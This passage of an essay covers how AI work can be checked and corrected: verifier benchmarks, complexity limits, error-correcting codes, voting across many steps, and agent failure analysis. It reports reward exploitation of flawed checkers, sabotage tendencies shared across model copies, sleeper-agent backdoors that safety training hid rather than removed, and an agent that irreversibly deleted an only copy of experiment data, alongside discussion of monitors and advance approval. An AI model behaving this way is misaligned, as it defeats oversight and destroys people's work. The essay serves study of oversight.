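Stav and colleagues did not give the models the same extra time for a fresh attempt, so some of the gain may come from further thinking rather than checking. The satisfiability result still contradicts the idea that self-criticism generally makes answers worse.

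Later papers support a narrower version of the older finding. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that small models often turn right answers into wrong ones, while models with 12 billion parameters or more make better use of feedback. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) still describes self-correction without outside feedback as difficult.

Strong models may also make errors that are harder for them to detect. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one did. The proposed explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer slips, so a larger share of its remaining errors come from deeper misunderstandings, which also affect its review.

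### Writing a checker for every valid solution

Developers increasingly ask AI agents to write programs that check other agents' work. Developers can use these programs to choose which solutions to reward in training. Writing such a program can be harder than doing the task, because a solver needs only one valid solution, while the program must accept every valid solution and reject the rest.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, including calling software tools, handling customer requests and repairing code. It ran each checker on hidden test cases, 4,993 in all, which included unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attempts to cheat.

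| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Cheating attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% | 4.0% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Some checkers rejected everything, however, which makes the high rejection rates less impressive. These checkers caused 88 to 96 per cent of the false rejections in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed.

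One task was to handle a customer's request about a credit card. GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted operations, but the list omitted a harmless query that the task allowed. The checker then rejected all nine valid solutions. Astra's tests missed the error because its own test solution didn't include the query, and it never confirmed that any complete solution passed.

False acceptances do the most harm when valid solutions are rare. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 proposed solutions are valid, and a checker accepts valid and invalid solutions at Astra's average rates. It would accept about 67 valid solutions and 49 invalid ones, so about 42 per cent of the solutions it accepts would be invalid.

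The figures in *VerifierBench* show that today's best models are far from reliable at writing checkers. They do not establish that writing a checker is harder for these models than solving the task, because *VerifierBench* does not report how often the same models solve the tasks. Benchmark designers also write faulty checkers. Yin and colleagues excluded all 37 tasks they had taken from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the official checker counted skipped tests as passes.

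### How much a transformer can compute

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that theory puts firmer limits on checking by language models. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does a limited amount of work for each. For a prompt of N tokens, they estimate this work at about N²d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They claim that a model, or an agent built on one, will unavoidably "hallucinate" if the prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N. They conclude that one agent cannot in general check another's solution to such a task.

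A model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately cannot carry out a calculation that needs more steps than it has time for, but this does not support the broader conclusion.

One of the paper's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, which is 2n² numbers, so N is at least 2n² and N²d is at least 4n⁴d. By the paper's own formula, the model therefore has more than enough operations for the task, though it may still get the answer wrong.

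They also assume that checking a solution takes at least as many steps as finding it. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that this is false for matrix multiplication. Suppose someone multiplies the matrix with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 by the matrix with rows 5, 6 and 7, 8, and claims that the product has rows 19, 22 and 43, 51. (The last number should be 50.) Freivalds' method works like this:

1. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, say 1, 1.
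2. Multiplying the second matrix by this column gives 11, 15. Multiplying the first matrix by that result gives 41, 93.
3. Multiplying the claimed product by the original column gives 41, 94. The results differ, so the claim is false.

Two of the four possible columns expose this error, and for any wrong product, at least half of the possible columns do. Twenty rounds therefore miss an error less than once in a million attempts. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

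A model can also do more computation by writing more tokens before it answers. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers of a certain design can solve exactly the problems in P if they can write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens. Checking an NP certificate is a problem in P, so suitable transformers could check any such certificate.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. They argue that each step still has the same bound, but an ordinary processor also does a limited amount of work per step, and it performs long calculations by taking many steps. Their other argument, that models have too few tokens, is better. If a model records one elementary step per token, 100,000 tokens cover a task of n³ steps only up to n = 46.

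Tools largely remove the limit on work per token. Sikka and Sikka point out that confirming the shortest route through 20 cities by brute force means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. Their example excludes faster methods, but a standard algorithm from the 1960s needs only about 420 million steps, which an agent that can run code could finish in seconds. No tool makes the general problem easy, however.

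The theorems about what transformers can compute prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The Sudoku results show that this difference can be large.

### Whether a system has understood its rules

Developers often give a model written principles and train it on its own assessments of whether answers comply. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks how hard it is for a system to verify its reading of such principles. In his simplified version of the problem, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints rule out certain combinations. The system must decide whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

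Young proves that this problem is NP-complete by translating 3-SAT directly into it. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term, its two truth values become the term's two meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint.

His example has three terms:

- "Helpful" means doing what users request or serving their best interests.
- "Honest" means avoiding falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions.
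- "Privacy" means not sharing data or not recording conversations.

One constraint is that a system that does what users request must be able to record conversations. The other is that a system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests. Five of the eight possible readings satisfy both. The example is an easy special case, because each constraint involves only two terms and problems of that kind are in P however many terms the whole problem has.

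The theorem is also about finding a consistent reading, not checking one. A checker can test a proposed reading against every constraint in polynomial time, though a consistent reading might still differ from what the developer meant.

Young therefore defines a second problem, which is to decide whether a valid reading exists and all valid readings agree on the terms that matter for safety. In the example they disagree about "helpful", and two conflicting readings are enough to prove the disagreement. Young suggests that a system should then stop and ask a person.

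He conjectures that this second problem is complete for DP, a class of problems that combine an NP condition with a coNP condition. A short argument confirms this, starting with two unrelated sets of constraints and a safety-critical term t. The first set must always hold, but the second must hold only if t has its second meaning. Valid readings then exist and agree on t exactly when the first set has a solution and the second does not. Deciding whether this is the case is a standard DP-complete problem.

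Young infers that a system that quickly answers questions about a complex set of rules cannot have verified its understanding completely. This does not follow for a particular set of rules, because developers could run a SAT solver on it once, before release, and the solver might finish in milliseconds. Young objects that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers look for it. But attackers choose only the prompts, and developers can keep the rules simple. Young himself recommends rules of the form "if these conditions hold, this follows", which a computer can apply one after another without searching.

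The theorem also assumes that someone has already turned principles written in ordinary language into exact terms and constraints.

### How long people take to check

Using an AI system can take longer than doing a task by hand, even when checking the system's work is twice as fast as doing the task. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand, checking takes half an hour, and a person who rejects the system's work has to do the task from scratch. If 44 per cent of the work is acceptable, the average time is 30 minutes plus 56 per cent of an hour, or about 64 minutes. The system saves time only if the fraction of the hour spent checking is smaller than the share of work that passes.

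Figures like these are realistic for early tools. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9 per cent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The trial did not directly compare checking code with writing it, and AI coding tools have improved greatly since.

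How accurately people check an AI's answer depends on whether they have something definite to look for. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, participants who could question a single AI adviser about unfamiliar science were no more accurate than if they had guessed. A programmer who is given an input that crashes the code only has to run the code on it to confirm the bug.

The same contrast applies to proofs. Once Lean has accepted a formal proof, people only have to read the statement it proves, but they have to check every step of a proof in ordinary language for gaps.

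AI systems do not yet replace expert graders of such proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared frontier models with experts at grading proposed solutions to the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad. Their grading method improved a standard measure of agreement by 26.4 per cent over the best earlier method. They also used repeated self-criticism to produce realistic flawed proofs, which suggests that a model's ability to criticise can also help disguise errors.

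### Which tasks are easier to check

Checking is clearly easier when a task has explicit rules that the checker can apply one at a time, as in satisfiability problems, or when a program can run the test. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks. A model must still apply the rules reliably, which smaller models could not do for Sudoku.

For factual questions, checking and answering are about equally hard if a model knows the fact well or does not know it at all. Checking is easier when the model has seen the fact often enough to recognise it but not to recall it. A search engine or a reliable document can help in all these cases, because it gives the checker information that the model lacks.

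Checking can be harder when the checker must anticipate every valid solution, as in *VerifierBench*, or when the claim is about every alternative, such as the claim that a route is the shortest. It is also harder when an error could be anywhere in a long argument and nobody points to it.

Matters of taste are hard to place on this scale. Davidson and colleagues note that people can recognise great writing without being able to produce it, and that models sometimes prefer a stronger model's work to their own. But nobody has an objective answer key for these judgements, so it is hard to tell whether a model recognises quality or only features that usually accompany it.

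This matters most when developers select or train heavily on a checker's scores. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) simulated a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Selecting the answer it scored highest out of 4,096 gave only half the improvement that a perfect checker would have given. The simulation assumes that the checker's errors stay random, but a system in training can learn to exploit them, as the baseline model did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

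## From detecting an error to correcting it

A checker that rejects a wrong answer does not supply the right one. Correction has four stages: detecting an error, locating the fault, repairing it, and confirming that the repair broke nothing else. The question at each stage depends on whether the goal is to correct one answer or a whole system.

| Stage | One answer | A whole system |
|---|---|---|
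| Detect | Is this output right? | Does any input make the system fail? |
| Locate | Which step went wrong? | Which part of the system causes the failure? |
| Repair | Which output would be right? | Which change would leave no failing input? |
| Confirm | Is the new output right? | Does the changed system never fail? |

A fast test for a single answer can also check the corrected answer. Confirming the repair of a whole system requires deciding whether every input is safe, which is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. Choosing the repair can be harder still, because it requires deciding whether there is a change after which every input is safe. Questions that combine "there is" with "for all" in this way belong one level above NP and coNP in the polynomial hierarchy.

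### One flipped bit

Coding theory, the study of how to send data reliably over unreliable channels, has the clearest examples of errors that can be corrected with little computation. In 1950, Richard Hamming of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced a code that adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single flipped bit among the seven.

The data go in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The sender chooses the check bits so that each of three groups contains an even number of ones:

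- group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The data 1011 become 0110011. Suppose the sixth bit flips on the way, so that 0110001 arrives. Group 1 still contains two ones, but group 2 now contains three and group 4 contains one, so these two groups fail the check for an even number of ones. The receiver adds the numbers of the failed groups, 2 + 4 = 6, and flips bit 6 back. This works because each position belongs to a different combination of groups, so the failed checks give the location of the error. Since a bit has only two values, the location is all the receiver needs to correct it.

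If bits 3 and 6 both flip, 0100001 arrives. Groups 1 and 4 fail, so the receiver flips bit 5. The result, 0100101, passes all three checks but stands for the data 0101. The repair has added a third error, and running the checks again will not reveal it. The repair is guaranteed to be correct only if at most one bit has flipped. A receiver who expects two errors can use the same code only to detect them, and ask the sender to resend the message.

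### Designed codes and arbitrary codes

Hamming's code is linear, which means that every check tests whether some group of bits contains an even number of ones. Engineers have since designed linear codes that correct many errors at once. BCH codes, for example, which date from 1959 and 1960, let the designer choose how many errors the code can correct, and a fast algebraic method finds those errors.

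The groups could also be arbitrary. The receiver would then know which checks had failed, but would have to search for the smallest set of flipped bits that would cause those failures. With 1,000 bits and 50 errors, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets. Berlekamp, McEliece and Van Tilborg (1978) proved in *On the inherent intractability of certain coding problems* that this problem is NP-complete for linear codes in general.

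Even determining how many errors an arbitrary code could correct can be hard. That depends on the code's minimum distance, the smallest number of flips that turns one valid word into another. Hamming's code has a minimum distance of three. Vardy (1997), in *The intractability of computing the minimum distance of a code*, proved that computing the minimum distance is NP-hard.

McEliece used this contrast to encrypt messages. The textbook *Cryptography* describes his idea of disguising an easily decoded code as an arbitrary one. A sender hides a message by adding errors to it, and only someone who knows the code's hidden structure can remove them quickly. The same code can therefore be easy or hard to decode, depending on what the decoder knows about its design.

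Correcting an error takes little computation when a designer has built in redundancy that locates the fault. Training does not build such redundancy into the weights of a language model, so when the model gives a wrong answer, no pattern of failed checks identifies the weights responsible. The results on codes are a reason to look for redundancy that developers can add around a model, although they do not prove that repairing networks is hard.

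### Right answers from a faulty program

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described how to check a single answer from an untrusted program. Their checker may also run the program on other inputs. It accepts the answer if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects it if the answer is wrong.

Suppose a program has to say whether two diagrams of points and lines are the same apart from their labels, and it answers "different". The checker tosses a coin to pick one of the diagrams, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the diagrams are different, a correct program always answers correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram doesn't show which one the checker picked, so the program gives the expected reply only half the time. A false "different" passes twenty rounds of this test less than once in a million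 attempts.

Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to get correct answers from a program that is sometimes wrong. Warmbrand (2003) explains their method in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*. The method works for linear functions, for which f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Take the function that multiplies a number by 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 101. Suppose the program P computes it wrongly for five of the 101 possible inputs, and x = 20 is one of them. The user can still find f(20):

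1. The user picks a random number r from 0 to 100, say 50.
2. The user runs P on x + r, which is 70, and on r. The answers are 86 and 47.
3. The user subtracts the second from the first and gets 39, which is the right answer, because 7 × 20 = 140 and 140 − 101 = 39.

Let δ be the share of inputs on which P is wrong. Since r is random, P(r) is wrong with probability δ. The remainder of x + r after division by 101 is also equally likely to be any of the 101 values, so P(x + r) is wrong with probability δ too. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore at most 2δ, and if both are right, P(x + r) − P(r) equals f(x). This bound holds for every x, even one on which P always fails. In the example, the bound is 10/101, or just under 10 per cent. If the user makes eleven attempts and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error is below one in 3,000.

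The method turns a program that always fails on certain inputs into one that occasionally fails on any input, and repetition can correct occasional failures. Someone who sabotaged P at x = 20 would achieve almost nothing, because the user rarely runs P on 20.

The user still has to know that δ is small, but can test this without a list of correct answers. One test picks random x and y and compares P(x + y) with P(x) + P(y). A program that always outputs 0 would pass, so a second test checks that P(z + 1) is 7 more than P(z). Warmbrand gives a similar corrector for modular multiplication. It splits both factors at random and combines four of the program's answers. If the program is wrong on at most one input in 16, each attempt succeeds at least three-quarters of the time.

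Richard Lipton extended the idea to low-degree polynomials such as the permanent. So even when a function is extremely hard to compute, a program that gets most inputs right can be easy to correct.

The method requires that the answer to any question follows from the answers to random questions. Nobody knows, for example, how to use verdicts on random contracts to work out whether a particular contract is sound. A user can reword a question to a language model, but every version still contains whatever misled the model.

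### How errors build up over many steps

AI agents work in long sequences of steps, so small error rates matter. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and one error ruins the task, the agent completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts.

Voting is the simplest form of redundancy. If three independent answers are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6 per cent. Taking the majority of three at every step of the 100-step task raises the accuracy of each step from 99 to 99.97 per cent, and the chance of completing the task from 37 to 97 per cent. Voting once at the end, on the results of three complete runs, would help much less, because each run is more likely to be wrong than right.

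There is mixed evidence on how well this simple picture fits language models. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were given an explicit algorithm for a puzzle and had to list the moves. The results were consistent with small random errors accumulating. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead emphasises errors at a few key points in a text. On that account, voting helps when different attempts go wrong at different points. The paper cites work by Wang and colleagues in which taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy on school mathematics by 17.9 percentage points.

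### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting at every step of a far longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

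MAKER handles each move separately:

1. It gives a language model the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model answers with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. MAKER discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format.
4. It keeps collecting answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other, then makes that move.

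Suppose the model is right with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The right answer then wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote picks the wrong answer about once in a million moves, so the whole task would succeed about 34 per cent of the time. Increasing k to 4 divides the error rate by 99 and raises the chance of success to about 99 per cent.

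Each extra vote in the required lead, k, cuts the error rate so sharply that k has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The expected computation for s steps therefore grows in proportion to s log s. Asking the model for several moves per call would take much more computation, because separate answers rarely agree on a long sequence, and the amount needed rises exponentially with the length of the sequence.

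In the full run, k was 3 and MAKER made no errors. It needed at least three answers for every move, or more than three million in all. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the cost of several models and chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small one. They report that this saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models.

One move took 18 votes to settle. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook the bottom disk for the top one. Discarding long or badly formatted answers helped mainly because it removed some of these repeated mistakes.

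The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The strategy is known, each step has exactly one correct move, and the next call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could also solve the puzzle, but they chose it to measure reliability. In a preliminary test with less guidance, a version of the system broke multiplication problems into parts by itself. It solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with two six-digit numbers.

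*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies coding theory to groups of agents and finds that MAKER is structured like an error-correcting code but works differently, because its votes are random repetitions rather than fixed logical checks. A vote cannot detect a mistake that all the answers share, whereas a parity check can detect an error even when every copy of a message contains it.

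### Moves that a model usually gets wrong

MAKER's voting rule assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested the rule on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n checkers change places by sliding and jumping. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the strategy for solving the puzzle and required the winning answer at each step to lead by three votes. The model succeeded in 76 per cent of runs with n = 11 (143 moves) but in only 16 per cent with n = 12 (168 moves).

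The model made almost no errors on most moves. On a few, it was wrong more than half the time, typically because it left out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Voting increases the error rate on such moves. If the model is right 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right answer only 23 per cent of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers this further.

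Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to make the model look ahead when its first votes disagree. It predicts eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and these predictions vote on the next move. This raised success to 56 per cent with n = 12 and gave 76 per cent with n = 13, but used more than four times as many tokens as ordinary voting. At larger sizes, the first votes of other models often agreed on a wrong move, so the lookahead did not start. Pushkin and Abbé avoided this by using 70 first votes, which made unanimous mistakes less likely.

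Different models found different moves difficult. A vote among several models might therefore succeed where copies of one model fail.

### When voters share their errors

A vote among different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap, especially when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Replacing weak models with strong ones can therefore make their errors overlap more.

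*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

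A formula in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows how much correlation reduces the benefit of extra votes. If any two votes have correlation ρ, the average of N votes varies as much as the average of N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, 100 votes count as about 3.3 independent ones, and a million count as hardly more. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes the same point and recommends examining the reasoning behind the answers instead of only counting them.

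A substantial error rate can remain however many voters are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses models whose errors depend partly on a common factor. Its limit theorem implies that if each model is right 80 per cent of the time and the underlying correlation is 0.3, even an unlimited number of voters will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. If the correlation is 1, they will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single model.

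As a model is asked the same question more times, a vote among its answers converges on its most common answer. This can be the right one even if the model gives it less than half the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. But if the most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to return it. Voting among copies of a model also offers little protection against deliberate misbehaviour, because if training has given the model a tendency to sabotage a certain kind of task, every copy has that tendency.

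### Finding the first mistake in real work

Most work that people give to agents is less orderly than these puzzles. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. The agents still completed the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs with a mistake.

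The errors were far from independent. In software repair, agents made a mistake in 3.0 per cent of steps that followed a correct step, but in 40.4 per cent of steps that followed a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent. Multiplying the success rates of separate steps would account for neither this clustering nor the runs in which agents recovered from a mistake.

Noticing a mistake and repairing it were separate abilities. Agents that repaired software overlooked 76 per cent of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, yet completed the task 72 per cent of the time, because tests exposed the faults and confirmed the repairs. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but completed the task only 19 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the lower completion rate to poorer feedback. The tasks also differed in other ways, so feedback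 may not explain the whole difference.

AI judges had trouble locating the faults. Rahman and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best result was 26.8 per cent in software repair and 32.3 per cent in terminal work. Newer models may do better, but about 43 per cent of the failed runs had no single decisive mistake to find because the failure built up gradually.

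Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on human labels, and it located mistakes better than the six larger models. They also used Scout to choose among several complete attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench, and from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of software repair. Choosing another attempt avoids repairing the faulty one, but it works only if at least one attempt succeeded and the failed ones did no harm.

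### Repairing the model itself

Voting and selection do not change the faulty model. Developers also retrain models on the failures they find, which may remove a fault or only make it appear elsewhere.

The network with units P = ReLU(x + y) and Q = ReLU(x − y) shows how a fault can move. Suppose its output must stay between −¼ and 1 for all x and y between 0 and 1. The original output, P − Q, reaches 2 at x = y = 1. A developer who knows only about this counterexample might halve the weight on P:

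| Output | At x = 1, y = 1 | At x = 1, y = 0 | Range over all permitted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P − Q | 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| P/2 − Q | 1 | −½ | −½ to 1 |
| P/2 − Q/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The first repair fixes the known failure but creates a new one at x = 1, y = 0. Adding the new counterexample and also halving the weight on Q gives a network that meets the specification everywhere.

Fixing a list of known failures can be easy. If the developer changes only the weights in the final layer, the output at each listed input is a linear function of those weights, so linear programming can find weights that fix every listed failure, if such weights exist. The developer then searches for another counterexample, adds it to the list and repeats. But the developer can safely stop only when a verifier proves that no counterexample remains, which is the coNP question again. The process may also take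 far too long, because a system that fails on 2⁵⁰ unrelated inputs needs 2⁵⁰ repairs if each repair fixes only one.

Retraining a language model should do better, because the model is supposed to generalise from the failures in its training data to similar ones, but it may learn a narrower lesson. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied models they had trained to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. They found other prompts that also produced the misbehaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. This training could teach the models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the fault instead of removing it. The result shows that good behaviour on every known counterexample is weak evidence that a fault has gone, though it does not show how often ordinary faults survive retraining, because the researchers had planted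 these ones.

After a repair, a developer needs to run new tests for the old fault and retest behaviour that was right before. Sometimes a rule outside the model is safer than retraining. For instance, a final cap on the speed a controller sets corrects every excessive speed, and nobody has to find out which weights caused the error.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Correction needs time between an error and its consequences. A receiver repairs a garbled message before using it, and MAKER finishes voting before it moves a disk. An agent that acts first and checks later can correct a mistake only if someone can restore the earlier state.

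Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their agents' runs, none of which the task required. Of these actions, 75 per cent were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as a success, so a developer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to investigate. A simple text search for dangerous commands missed 77 per cent of the unsafe actions.

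The timing of a check can matter more than its accuracy. A monitor that recognises 95 per cent of harmful deletions prevents 95 per cent of the losses if it has to approve each deletion in advance, but none if it reads the log an hour later and there is no backup. Even with advance approval, about five of every 100 harmful deletions get through, which might be tolerable for test files but not for a hospital's only copy of its patient records.

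Fixing failures one by one also assumes that the first failure will do limited damage. If that failure would be a disaster, the overseer needs evidence beforehand that it will not happen, and so still faces the "for all" question that correction seemed to avoid.

Developers can reduce the number of actions that need approval in advance. If "delete" only moves a file to a holding area for 30 days, people can reverse a wrong deletion, and only the command that empties the holding area needs advance approval. A delay before a payment leaves time to cancel it. But once an agent has emailed a confidential file to a stranger, nobody can undo the disclosure.
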